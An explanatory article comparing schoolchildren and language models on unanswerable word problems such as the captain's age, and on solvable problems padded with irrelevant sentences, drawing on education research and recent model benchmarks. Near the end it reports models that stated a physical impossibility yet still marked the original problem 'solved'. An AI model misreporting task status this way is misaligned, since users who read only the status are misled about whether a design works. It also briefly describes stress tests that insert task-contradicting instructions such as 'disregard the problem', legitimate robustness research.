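# Language models answering unanswerable or distractor-laden math problems like schoolchildren

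## How schoolchildren answer the captain's age problem

A word problem is a mathematics exercise that describes a real or imagined situation in ordinary language. Word problems appear in ancient Egyptian, Indian and Chinese texts, and one of their main purposes in school is to teach pupils to apply arithmetic in everyday life, according to Verschaffel, Van Dooren and colleagues (2010), in *Reconceptualising Word Problems as Exercises in Mathematical Modelling*. Most have a single answer, which pupils reach by calculating with the numbers in the text.

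Some math word problems have no answer. The best-known says that a boat is carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asks how old the captain is. Most of the young French pupils given this problem in a 1980 study calculated an age, even though the animals have no bearing on it. Gustave Flaubert had jokingly asked for a captain's age in an 1841 letter to his sister Caroline, telling her only such details as that the ship had left Boston with cotton, its mainmast was broken, and it had twelve passengers.

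Like schoolchildren, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compute answers to some problems that have none, so people who study these models are now interested in the captain problem. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) gave five models this problem and others like it, and argued that the models take the same shortcut as the pupils.

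### The Grenoble experiment

The 1980 study came from the elementary-school team at the IREM of Grenoble, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching. According to IREM de Grenoble's *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* (1980), the team's members all believed that children check whether the facts in a problem fit the question. One member tested this by giving the sheep-and-goats problem to 97 pupils, and 76 of them (78%) used the numbers in the text to give the captain an age.

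The pupils were in CE1 and CE2, the second and third years of French primary school, when children are about seven to nine. Later accounts get some of the details wrong. Molina, Strohmaier and Reiss (2018), in *I added the numbers, it's math!*, put 20 sheep and 6 goats on the ship and place the pupils in first and second grade. Strohmaier and colleagues give the correct animals and percentage, but also the wrong grades. The one-year error matters because the original team went on to find a large effect of age.

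For the follow-up, the team wrote six "absurd" problems on the same pattern. In one, pupils had to find the age of the speaker's father, given that the speaker had 4 lollipops in one pocket and 9 caramels in the other. In another, they had to find a shepherd's age from the 125 sheep and 5 dogs in a sheepfold. Seven CE classes and six CM classes (the fourth and fifth years, about ages nine to eleven) worked on the problems individually in writing. Each problem also came with the question "What do you think of this problem?", which let pupils object and still give an answer.

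| What the pupil did | CE (171 pupils) | CM (118 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an age, no doubt expressed | 127 (74%) | 23 (19%) |
| Gave an age, but expressed doubt | 16 (9%) | 13 (11%) |
| Wrote that the question has no possible answer | 20 (12%) | 74 (63%) |
| Estimated an age without using the numbers | 0 | 5 (4%) |
| Handed in a blank sheet | 8 (5%) | 3 (3%) |

The team summed this up as about three quarters of the younger pupils finding an age, against about a third of the older ones. These fractions seem to count different things, because the first leaves out pupils who gave an age but expressed doubts, while the second is only right if they are included. Counting everyone who calculated an age gives 84% of the younger pupils and 31% of the older ones. The drop is steep on any count, and most of the older pupils abstained, as a sensible adult would, by saying that the problem has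 no answer as it stands or by asking for what is missing.

The team gave one class of 28 pupils two of the problems in a row. In the first, a boat carries 36 sheep, 10 fall into the water, and the question is the captain's age. In the second, a classroom has 7 rows of 4 tables, and the question is the teacher's age. Nine of the 28 pupils said they could not solve the boat problem but then answered the classroom problem, giving the teacher's age as 28. Nathalie complained that the boat problem went from sheep to a captain, but she found the classroom problem fairly easy. Peter thought the classroom problem was "less stupid" than the other. The pupils may have accepted it because they associate tables with teachers, or because 28 is a believable age for a teacher, but the experiment can't show which.

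An older pupil, in CM1, divided the 125 sheep by the 5 dogs and got 25. Asked why, the child explained that adding gives 130, which is a bit big, and subtracting gives 120, which is big too, whereas 25 is all right. The child used real-world knowledge only to choose among operations, and never raised the question of whether any of them could give the shepherd's age. Another pupil, in CE1, was told that he had 10 red pencils in his left pocket and asked his own age. He answered 20. When the adult objected that he knew perfectly well he was not 20, he replied that it was the adult's fault for not giving him the right numbers.

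The team warned against concluding that pupils don't care what a problem is about, and it gave much of its attention to the textbooks. In one textbook problem, French armies win 624 victories in 26 years, and the pupil must find how many they won each year. In another, a boy 1.60 metres tall has to hammer in a nail at a height of 2.45 metres. He climbs on a table, which brings his head level with the spot, and the pupil must find the height of the table. The team had also noticed that when children invent problems, they always keep the form of a problem but only sometimes its logic. It wanted to abolish only those word problems whose stories had become ridiculous.

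*Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* is limited evidence. It is a short report by teachers for teachers, and its 78% figure comes from 97 children answering one problem. It pools the six follow-up problems into one count, so readers can't tell which drew the most answers, and it reports no ordinary problems for comparison. The report still caused a public controversy in France, but more than a decade passed before anyone measured the habit with better methods.

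### Two routes through a word problem

Researchers in mathematics education usually describe solving a word problem as a series of steps. The pupil reads the text and builds a situation model, a mental picture of what the problem describes. From this picture, the pupil derives a mathematical model, which consists of the relevant quantities and the operations that connect them. The pupil then calculates the result and checks it against the situation to see whether it is reasonable.

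A pupil can answer much more quickly by picking out the numbers and a keyword or two and turning them straight into a calculation, without building a situation model. Researchers call this direct translation.

The approaches differ on a problem about planks. Steve buys four planks, each 2.5 metres long. How many 1-metre planks can he saw from them?

With direct translation, the pupil multiplies 4 by 2.5 to get 10 metres of wood, divides by 1 metre, and writes 10. The arithmetic is correct. A pupil with a situation model imagines the sawing. Each 2.5-metre plank gives two 1-metre pieces and a half-metre leftover. Steve can't usefully join the leftovers, so he gets 4 × 2 = 8 pieces.

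Strohmaier and colleagues add a variant in which Steve has four containers, each holding 2.5 litres of water, and wants to fill 1-litre bottles. Here the answer is 10, because water from different containers can be combined. Both problems have the same numbers and the same obvious calculation, but they differ in a fact about wood and water that the text never states. A pupil who skips the situation model has no way of noticing this difference.

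The water problem is a standard problem (s-problem in the education literature), a word problem that pupils can solve by applying arithmetic directly to the numbers given. The planks problem is a problematic problem (p-problem), which pupils get wrong if they ignore the real situation it describes. Direct translation is fast and nearly always right on standard problems, which are most of what pupils see.

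The captain problem is unanswerable, meaning that its text does not determine a single valid answer. A pupil cannot work out the captain's age even by picturing the boat carefully. The planks problem does have a good answer, but the shortcut misses it. The categories overlap somewhat, because certain problematic problems only allow a range of answers. If Bruce lives 17 kilometres from school and Alice lives 8 kilometres from the same school, their homes may be anywhere from 9 to 25 kilometres apart.

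### The 1994 study of problematic problems

Verschaffel, De Corte and Lasure introduced the distinction between standard and problematic problems in 1994, in a study of 75 fifth-graders, aged ten and eleven, in the Flemish part of Belgium. The pupils took a written test of ten pairs of problems during a normal mathematics lesson. Each pair had a standard problem and a problematic one that looked much like it.

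In the standard problem of one pair, Pete invited 8 boys and 4 girls to his birthday party, and pupils had to work out how many friends he invited. In the problematic version, Carl has 5 friends and Georges has 6, they give a party together, and all their friends come. Pupils had to work out how many friends are there. Adding gives 11, which is wrong if the boys have any friends in common. Other problematic items were the planks problem, one about the distance between Bruce's and Alice's homes, and one about a flask filling from a tap at a steady rate. The water in the flask is 4 centimetres deep after 10 seconds, and pupils had to find its depth after 30 seconds. Multiplying by three gives 12 centimetres, which is only right if the flask has straight sides.

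The test also invited pupils to explain or comment on their answers. The researchers counted a reaction as realistic if the answer took the situation into account, or if the pupil gave the routine answer but added a remark showing awareness of the difficulty. On the planks problem, the answer 8 counted as realistic, and so did 10 if the pupil also wrote that Steve would have a hard time putting the half-metre pieces together. By this generous rule, the reactions of the 16 younger pupils in Grenoble who calculated an age and doubted it would also have counted as realistic.

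Even so, only 17% of all reactions to the problematic problems were realistic, De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer report in *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*. The share was 49% and 59% on two of the ten problems, and between 0% and 17% on the other eight. On the matching standard problems, close to 100% of the answers were correct. The children could do the arithmetic, but almost all of them failed to consider whether the calculation fit the real situation or whether the result made sense in it.

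Problems in which a division leaves a remainder drew the most realistic answers, both in this study and in later ones. The buses problem, for example, asks how many buses are needed to carry 450 soldiers at 36 to a bus. The division gives 12.5, but the number of buses must be whole. Verschaffel and colleagues suggest that such problems are easier because pupils need the real world only at the end, to interpret the result, whereas the party problem requires thinking about friendship before calculating. They add that other explanations are possible. A simpler one might be that 12.5 looks wrong as a number of buses, while 11 doesn't look wrong as an answer to the party problem.

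Other studies have found much the same result. Greer published a parallel study of 13- and 14-year-olds in Northern Ireland in 1993, and other teams repeated the work in countries including China, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Switzerland and Venezuela. Some of these researchers had expected their own pupils to do better and were disappointed. In the Hungarian replication, by Csíkos, 19% of boys and 8% of girls reacted realistically to the planks problem. It was the only one of the ten problems with a significant difference between boys and girls, and Csíkos thought that boys of that age might have had more experience of sawing planks.

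The effect of age is less clear. The older pupils in Grenoble abstained far more often than the younger ones, and studies in China also found improvement with age on problematic problems. But the German researcher Radatz reported in 1983 that the share of children who try to solve nonsensical problems rises from kindergarten to fourth grade. In *A Cross-sectional Analysis of Students' Answers to a Realistic Word Problem*, Ambrus, Herendiné Kónya and colleagues (2019) asked Hungarian pupils how many days a king's valet has served if he gets one gold coin for each week of service and has saved 6 coins. The routine answer is 42. A realistic answer allows for the part of the week in which he started and the time since he was last paid, giving a range of about 30 to 48 days.

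From second to sixth grade, the share of pupils answering 42 rose from 30% to about 80%, while the share giving realistic answers rose from zero to 3%. This is a harsh test, since 42 is a reasonable reply and few adults would bother to give the range. Still, these findings fit the Grenoble results better than they first appear to, because age may help a lot with an obviously absurd problem and hardly at all with one that looks normal.

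### Suspension of sense-making and the didactic contract

The American researcher Alan Schoenfeld gave the habit its usual name, "suspension of sense-making", in 1991. It means solving a school problem without asking whether the problem or its answer makes sense. The word "suspension" fits because pupils who write 10 for the planks may know how wood behaves but set that knowledge aside during the exercise. The term describes what pupils do but doesn't explain why they do it.

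One explanation comes from the French researcher Guy Brousseau, who uses the term "didactic contract" for the unspoken expectations between teacher and pupil, such as the expectation that every problem has an answer. Brousseau (2003), in *Glossaire de quelques concepts de la théorie des situations didactiques en mathématiques*, defines it as the mutual obligations and penalties that each side imposes on the other, or believes it imposes, with regard to the knowledge in question. He points out that it is not a real contract, because nobody states it openly or freely agrees to it, and nobody can list in advance what would break it. It becomes visible when something goes wrong, because teacher and pupil then behave as though they had had an agreement all along. The boy with the red pencils is an example, since in his view he had done his part and the adult had supplied the wrong numbers.

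De Corte and colleagues spell out what pupils seem to believe about word problems:

- Every problem from a teacher or textbook is solvable and makes sense.
- It has one correct answer, which is an exact number.
- The text contains everything needed to find that answer.
- The way to find it is to calculate with the numbers in the text, almost certainly with all of them.
- If the story clashes with what you know about the world, don't worry too much.

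A pupil who follows these rules in an ordinary lesson will mostly be right. Applied to the captain problem, they give the answer 36. On this view, the child is behaving reasonably and the researcher has broken the contract. The account is attractive, but De Corte and colleagues themselves call the list of rules a hypothetical construct with little direct evidence behind it. Experiments that vary the setting, or warn pupils about odd problems, test the account more directly.

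The contract continues beyond primary school. Schoenfeld (2024), in *Rethinking mathematics education*, recalls finding an "unspoken didactical contract" among strong undergraduates at Berkeley in the 1970s. The teacher shows students what they are responsible for, the homework mostly repeats it, and students who do the homework do well on the tests. His students were very good at the mathematics they had been taught and had almost no practice with anything else.

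### How language models produce an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Strohmaier and colleagues infer that a model completing "three plus two is" does no addition and has only learned that "five" usually follows. But the procedure alone is not enough to determine what kind of computation happens inside the model.

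A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the written steps can change the answer. On the planks problem, a model is more likely to answer 8 if it has first written about the half-metre leftovers.

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5, is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. The model can use this text to try an approach, check it and start again, and in principle also to notice that a problem makes no sense.

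Outcome-rewarded training is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score depends on whether the final answer matches a reference answer, not on the reasoning before it. If the reference answer is always a number, a model can sometimes score by guessing but never by abstaining.

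## Five language models on problems written to test children

Many researchers have given word problems to language models, but hardly any have used the problems that misled the pupils in Grenoble and Flanders. Strohmaier and colleagues searched the literature up to the end of 2024 and found 213 studies, which drew on 84 collections of problems. The most popular collections consist mostly of standard problems. Only three studies took problems from research on mathematics education. They used modelling tasks, classic puzzles and probability exercises, but not the captain or planks problems. In 2025 the team ran its own test.

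### How the test worked

The team assembled 287 problems. It drew 100 at random from GSM8K, a set of school problems published by OpenAI researchers, and 100 from SVAMP, a set of simpler problems that need only one or two operations. Another 48 came from mathematics education. These included 20 problems from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. In case the models had seen the published versions in training, the team also wrote 20 new problems with the same mathematics in a different story. The remaining 39 came from four studies of children, including the Grenoble report and the 1994 Belgian study.

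Five OpenAI models each answered every problem five times: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5. Only o3 and GPT-5 are reasoning models. The paper's first author coded all 7,175 answers by hand. A second person independently coded 8% of them, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Hand coding is unusual in this field, where most studies use a program to compare the final number with a reference answer. Such a program can't detect when a model remarks that the question makes no sense.

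The team sorted the problems into four types:

| Type | Problems | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 213 | Arithmetic with the numbers in the text gives the right answer | 4 bags hold 36 cookies in equal numbers. How many cookies are in each bag? |
| Contextual | 27 | The obvious calculation gives an unrealistic answer | How many 1-metre planks can Steve saw from his 2.5-metre planks? |
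| Weird | 20 | The calculation works, but the story is unrealistic | 27 unicorns are left. A third live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. How many female Scottish unicorns are there? |
| Nonsensical | 27 | A fact is missing or the situation is impossible | How old is the captain of the ship with the sheep and goats? |

The nonsensical problems are the unanswerable ones. The team calls every problem except the standard ones a p-problem, which extends the older term to include problems with no answer.

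Each answer then got one of five codes:

| Code | What the model did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Misused the numbers, chose a wrong operation or miscalculated | GPT-3.5-turbo reasoned that if boys average 140 cm, half of them must be shorter than that |
| Solved | Calculated with the given numbers and made no comment | o3 multiplied savings of $275 a week by a harvest season of 1,181 weeks |
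| Noticed | Remarked on the problem, then calculated anyway | GPT-4.1 found that Jill has −3 peaches, called this unusual and carried on |
| Addressed | Changed the problem or added an assumption to get a sensible answer | o3 put card sales for the three months after December at about 0, because people stop buying Christmas cards |
| Declined | Stated that the problem has no meaningful answer | GPT-3.5-turbo wrote that the captain's age is not directly related to the number of animals |

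A "solved" mark therefore reflects well on a model only for some problems. For example, o3 multiplied using a harvest season of 1,181 weeks, which is more than 22 years, without commenting on its length.

The acceptable codes depended on the type of problem. A standard problem had to be coded "solved" and a contextual one "addressed". For a weird problem, any code except "wrong" was acceptable. For a nonsensical one, the model had to address the flaw or decline to answer. On contextual and nonsensical problems, a model got no credit if it pointed out a flaw but calculated an answer anyway. The Belgian researchers had given their pupils credit for such remarks, so the models' percentages aren't directly comparable with the children's 17%.

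### What the models answered

| Problem set | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of children | 51.3% | 56.9% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Mathematics education | 79.2% | 84.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| GSM8K | 82.6% | 95.0% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| SVAMP | 78.6% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 92.4% |

The table gives the share of acceptable answers on each set. On standard problems, the models got between 86% and 100% right, and o3 solved all 213 in each of its five attempts. It also had a perfect score on both the published and rewritten versions of the PISA problems.

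On the problems from the studies of children, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 80% for GPT-5. Progress had nearly stopped by GPT-5, which gave only one more acceptable answer out of 195 than o3.

The models improved a lot on contextual problems. GPT-3.5-turbo took the real situation into account in 47% of its answers and o3 in 85%. They still did badly on one problem from Greer's 1993 study. A man wants to stretch a rope between two poles 12 metres apart but has only pieces 1.5 metres long. How many must he tie together? Dividing gives 8, but every knot uses up some rope, so he needs more. The models answered correctly in only one of 25 attempts, which was by GPT-5.

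All five models declined to answer about a third of the nonsensical problems, with no clear advantage for the newer models. They mostly declined captain-type problems, in which the question plainly has nothing to do with the numbers. The generations differed in how they handled subtler flaws. GPT-3.5-turbo pointed out a flaw but calculated anyway in 3% of cases, compared with 16% for o3, and GPT-5 repaired the problem in 24%. Although o3 made no mistakes on standard problems, it computed an answer to 29% of the nonsensical ones without comment.

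### The nonsense in SVAMP

The team found that 17 of the 100 SVAMP problems were weird and another 9 were nonsensical, though they had expected every problem from SVAMP and GSM8K to be standard. SVAMP still gives a numerical answer for each of the nine nonsensical problems.

This helps to explain why four of the five models scored lower on SVAMP (between 91.6% and 93.2%) than on GSM8K, although SVAMP's exercises are easier. A model that handled every standard and weird problem properly, but calculated an answer to all nine nonsensical ones, would score exactly 91%. o3 scored 91.6%, which is three more correct answers out of 500. So unless it made mistakes on some of the weird problems, it declined or repaired SVAMP's nonsensical problems in only 3 of 45 attempts.

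It did far better on the 18 nonsensical problems from the studies of children, where the published percentages imply that between 63 and 70 of its 90 answers were acceptable. A problem that asks for a shepherd's age based on the number of his dogs is obviously absurd, but one that leaves Jill with −3 peaches looks like an ordinary exercise until someone does the subtraction.

The nine problems are a little embarrassing because Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) introduced SVAMP, in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, to expose programs that solve word problems by shortcuts. They and their colleagues wrote variations on 100 existing problems, for example by changing the question or swapping who gives pencils to whom. They also wrote an equation for every new problem that produces the answer from the numbers. A volunteer from outside the project then checked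 the final 1,000 problems for grammar and logic. This format cannot represent a problem without an answer, and it builds in the pupils' rule that you solve a problem by calculating with the numbers in the text.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), an audit at MIT, found flaws at a similar rate. The auditors gave 300 SVAMP problems to several models and inspected by hand each one that at least one model got wrong. They judged 27 problems to be badly written and found 3 more with a wrong reference answer. In one of those 3, you have 14 bags with an equal number of cookies, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in total, and must work out how many bags of cookies you have. The text gives the answer, 14, but the reference answer is 2, which is 28 divided by 14. This is the mistake of a child who calculates with the numbers without reading the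 problem. After the auditors cleaned up the sample, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3.

Vendrow and colleagues and Strohmaier and colleagues both found that 9% of SVAMP's problems were bad, but the match is partly luck. Vendrow's team also removed problems that were merely ambiguous, so it was evidently using a stricter standard. It threw out 26 of 300 problems from GSM8K, where Strohmaier's team found nothing nonsensical among 100. A model that correctly abstains on one of SVAMP's nonsensical problems loses a mark.

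### Do the models make sense of the problems?

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models don't make sense of word problems, partly because of how they are trained. The usual training collections reward one definite number and contain very few examples of refusing to answer, so models get little practice at refusing. The team's more ambitious claim is that because a model processes a word problem as a string of tokens, like any other text, it translates the problem directly into a solution without building a situation model or a mathematical model. This would explain why models do so well on standard problems and poorly on those where the story matters.

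It doesn't follow that a language model has no picture of what it is talking about just because it produces one word at a time. People also speak one word at a time, and nobody concludes this about them.

The team's own results also cast doubt on its suggestion that a model brings in the context only when it can't solve a problem otherwise. The planks problem is easy to "solve" without the context, by multiplying and dividing, yet o3 used the context in 85% of its answers to contextual problems like this one. Perhaps its training data included education research on the planks problem, but direct translation would not have led it to use the context.

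Experiments on their behaviour showed that some older programs did work by direct translation. When Patel and colleagues deleted the question from each test problem and left only the story, the best program still gave the expected answer 64% of the time on one collection and 78% on another. They also built a program without information about word order, which did nearly as well as more elaborate ones on one collection. It usually relied on a single word. Given a problem in which John delivers 3 letters at every house and 24 letters in all, it multiplied because of the word "every" and answered that he visited 72 houses.

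Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked inside a small language model to see whether it did something better. They trained it from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what it had seen. Each problem lists relations between quantities in shuffled order. For example, the number of backpacks in each film studio might equal the number in each dance studio plus some other quantity. The question asks for one number at the end of a chain of these relations, and some of the listed quantities are irrelevant to the answer. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts, which keeps the numbers small. The solutions it trained on calculate only what the question requires.

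The model got 99% of new problems of the same kind right, and it did fairly well on problems that needed more steps than any in its training. The researchers had kept the solution patterns in the test problems out of the training data, so it can't have been filling in memorised templates. It also rarely calculated a quantity it didn't need, so it must work out which quantities matter before it writes the first step.

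To find out where, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one particular fact from a model's internal activity. They kept the model's weights fixed, gave it a problem and recorded its activity just before it began its solution. From that activity, the probe predicted whether the answer depended on a given quantity, and it was right at least about 95% of the time on the main test problems. A probe on an untrained model did much worse, so the information came from what the model had learned. When the model wrote an unnecessary step, the probe had usually already classed that quantity as necessary. This makes it more likely that the model was using the information, although only an experiment that altered the internal activity could confirm it.

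A program that predicts tokens can evidently build a mathematical model before it answers, so the argument from tokens fails as a general argument. But Ye and colleagues don't show that such a program builds a situation model. They deliberately wrote problems that require no common sense, avoiding sentences about a burning candle, for example, because the reader must know that candles get shorter. Their model therefore had no chance to learn that nobody can glue half-planks together. Every problem it saw had an answer, and it was tiny compared with GPT-5.

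A question that spread online in early 2026 comes closer to testing everyday knowledge. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), it began with a post on the social network Mastodon asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash one's car. The poster tried four chatbots, and all recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Like the planks problem, the question contains a misleading number and depends on an unstated fact.

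*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how much the need to bring the car affects models' answers about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. It compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" at various distances, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking is fine. At 100 metres, six of the seven preferred walking to the car wash. As the distance grew, all seven leaned further towards driving, in much the same way for both destinations. The car wash only increased the preference for driving by a roughly constant amount. Someone who pictures the scene would ignore the distance, because the car has to be at the car wash however short the trip is.

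So the purpose of the trip did affect the models' answers, but only as one consideration among others, when it should have decided them. That puts the models somewhere between "make sense" and "don't make sense". The experiment also required an immediate choice, with no chain of thought in which a model might have taken the car into account.

### The prompt and the fame of the captain

In the 2025 study, every problem came with the instruction "You're solving a mathematical word problem". Strohmaier and colleagues chose it to match what a pupil knows in a mathematics lesson or when doing homework. That is sensible for judging a classroom tool, but it makes the answers harder to interpret. The instruction implies that the text is a proper problem and that the job is to solve it, which are the assumptions of the didactic contract. A model that works out a number may have missed the absurdity,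 or it may have noticed it and followed the instruction anyway. The team never ran the same problems without the instruction, but they say the models would probably do better on p-problems if a prompt told them to check the real-world side.

Changing the prompt greatly changed one model's answers to the car-wash question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports 20 trials in each of three conditions with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only a short set of instructions for structured reasoning, the model recommended driving every time. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt from a commercial product, it recommended driving in 30% of trials with one version and never with another. These results come from a single model and an everyday question, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to word problems. Still, a study that uses one fixed prompt can't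 separate what a model is able to notice from the effect of that prompt.

Another difficulty is that the captain problem is famous. Teachers and researchers have written about it since 1980, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has probably seen many explanations that it has no answer. The team worried about this kind of leak and wrote new versions of the PISA problems, but not of the problems from the studies of children, where leaks matter most.

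The captain problem's fame and its obvious absurdity would explain equally well why even GPT-3.5-turbo declined to give the captain's age, and why newer models declined no more often overall. Fame may also make models do worse, since articles about the problem repeat the answer 36. It doesn't guarantee success either, as the rope problem has been in print since 1993 and the models nearly always got it wrong.

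New problems with the same flaw would help settle this, as would familiar problems with the flaw removed. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) uses the second method to test people and models on riddles. In one classic riddle, there are 10 peaches, 7 are taken away and you now have 7, and the solver must explain how this is possible. In the altered version, you have 10 peaches and 3 are taken away, so 7 remain and there is nothing to explain. A solver who still offers a clever explanation is responding to the familiar riddle. The equivalent captain problem would mention the sheep and goats but also give the captain's year of birth, and a model that declined to answer it would be reciting a response to the original problem.

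### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these 287 problems on models newer than GPT-5. The original test also covered only one company's models, and models differ between companies. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports on a benchmark of nonsensical requests, most of them unrelated to mathematics. Until the autumn of 2025, models from every company went along with these requests at least half the time. Anthropic's Claude models then began to push back more than 70% of the time, far more often than the GPT and Gemini models.

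The closest recent test on calculation problems is from engineering. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound, and they made the other physically impossible by changing a value or an assumption. The prompts gave no warning of this, but every reply had to be marked "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models rejected the impossible problem in 78 of 90 replies (87%).

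In 11 of the 12 failures, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem and still marked the original as "solved". Strohmaier and colleagues would probably have coded those replies as "addressed", and so as acceptable. Yang and Wang rightly counted them as failures, because an engineer who reads only the status would believe that the original design works. The models' higher success rate in Yang and Wang's study may also be partly due to the reply format. The choice between "solved" and "cannot solve" implies that some problems may have no solution, which the pupils in Grenoble could only have guessed.

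## Irrelevant sentences added to solvable problems

Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

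The problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers mostly at Apple. The remark about size is a distractor, an irrelevant sentence or number added to a solvable problem. Distractors test for one of the rules pupils seem to follow, which is to use every number in the text when calculating. Because the problem still has a right answer, a program can mark thousands of attempts, which is much harder with the problem about the captain's age.

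The mistake is also milder than giving the captain an age. o1-mini correctly worked out that Oliver picked 88 kiwis on Sunday, and its only error was subtracting the five smaller ones.

### The first results, from 2023 and 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers and rules for filling them, such as that the answer must usually be a whole number. They filled each template 50 times to make 5,000 problems, which they called GSM-Symbolic. For a second set, they added a statement to the templates that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They called this set GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. They tested 25 models on both sets, showing each model eight worked examples before every problem and asking for a chain of thought.

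| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |

Every model lost accuracy. The study's best-known figure, a drop of "up to 65%", seems to be Phi-3-mini's loss in percentage points compared with the original GSM8K problems. The two o1 models, both early reasoning models, lost the least, but even o1-preview made about three times as many mistakes with the extra statement.

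Many of the mistakes look like direct translation. The models often multiplied when a problem contained the word "discount", whatever it referred to. Another problem lists the prices of school supplies and asks how much Liam should pay for them now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90, which is last year's price.

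Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, had found the same weakness in still older models. They added one sentence just before the question in each of 100 easy GSM8K problems. Some sentences fitted the story, and others were about something unrelated, such as a person's shoe size. The sentence might mention a stranger or a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and its number might be close in size to the others or far larger. The combinations made a set of 58,052 problems called GSM-IC, from which the team tested a sample of 4,000.

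OpenAI's Codex, writing a chain of thought, solved 95% of the original problems and 72% of those with an irrelevant sentence added. Accuracy fell further when the added sentence fitted the story (63%) than when it was on another topic (81%). The size of the number in the added sentence made little difference. Codex got every altered version right for only 6 of the 100 original problems.

An irrelevant sentence can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the model doesn't use the number in it. In one problem, Maria's $8 bar of soap lasts two months, and the question is how much a year's supply will cost. The correct answer is $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. Prompted in different ways, the model answered $96, $192 and $960, and only the last answer used the 10.

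When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 Codex solutions to each altered problem and took the majority answer, accuracy rose from 72% to 88%, and at least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the problems. So Codex could solve nearly all the altered problems, but not reliably. The original 95% is also a little inflated, because the team had picked problems that at least one of its prompting methods could solve. Any change of wording might have lowered accuracy by a few points, and the study didn't test a harmless rewording for comparison.

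### Models from 2025 and 2026

All of those models are now obsolete, and anyone else who wants to test current ones must use a substitute for GSM-NoOp because the team never released the set. Qu and Gomes (2026), who point this out in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, had to write their own version.

The nearest thing to an update is Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). Golsefid started from the same 100 problems and added irrelevant but plausible sentences at five levels of severity, with more sentences, and less obvious ones, at the higher levels. A language model checked that each addition was irrelevant. Golsefid tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's small phi4-mini, and counted a model as having collapsed at the first level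 where its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems.

By this measure, GPT-4o-mini failed on the added context, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled it well. All four models failed badly when the added text was an instruction that contradicted the task, such as a hint to use the wrong operation or a command to disregard the problem.

The 80% threshold is lenient, however. o1-preview's fall from 92.7% to 77.4% in 2024 would not have counted as a collapse, while GPT-4o-mini's fall to 54.1% would have. Golsefid's result therefore shows that a good model from 2025 no longer collapses when someone adds irrelevant sentences to a school problem, but it can't rule out a smaller effect.

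The distractors may have been too easy. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) write that a solver can spot many of them at a glance, such as the humidity level in a problem about how many cats a pet shop has left. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write subtler ones and criticise its own attempts. In one, Albert eats two large pizzas and two small ones, and the text also gives the number of slices in a medium pizza. These distractors lowered Llama2-7B's score by 22 points, compared with 6 for the set containing the pet shop problem. Llama2-7B dates from 2023, though, so the comparison is more informative about the distractors than about current models.

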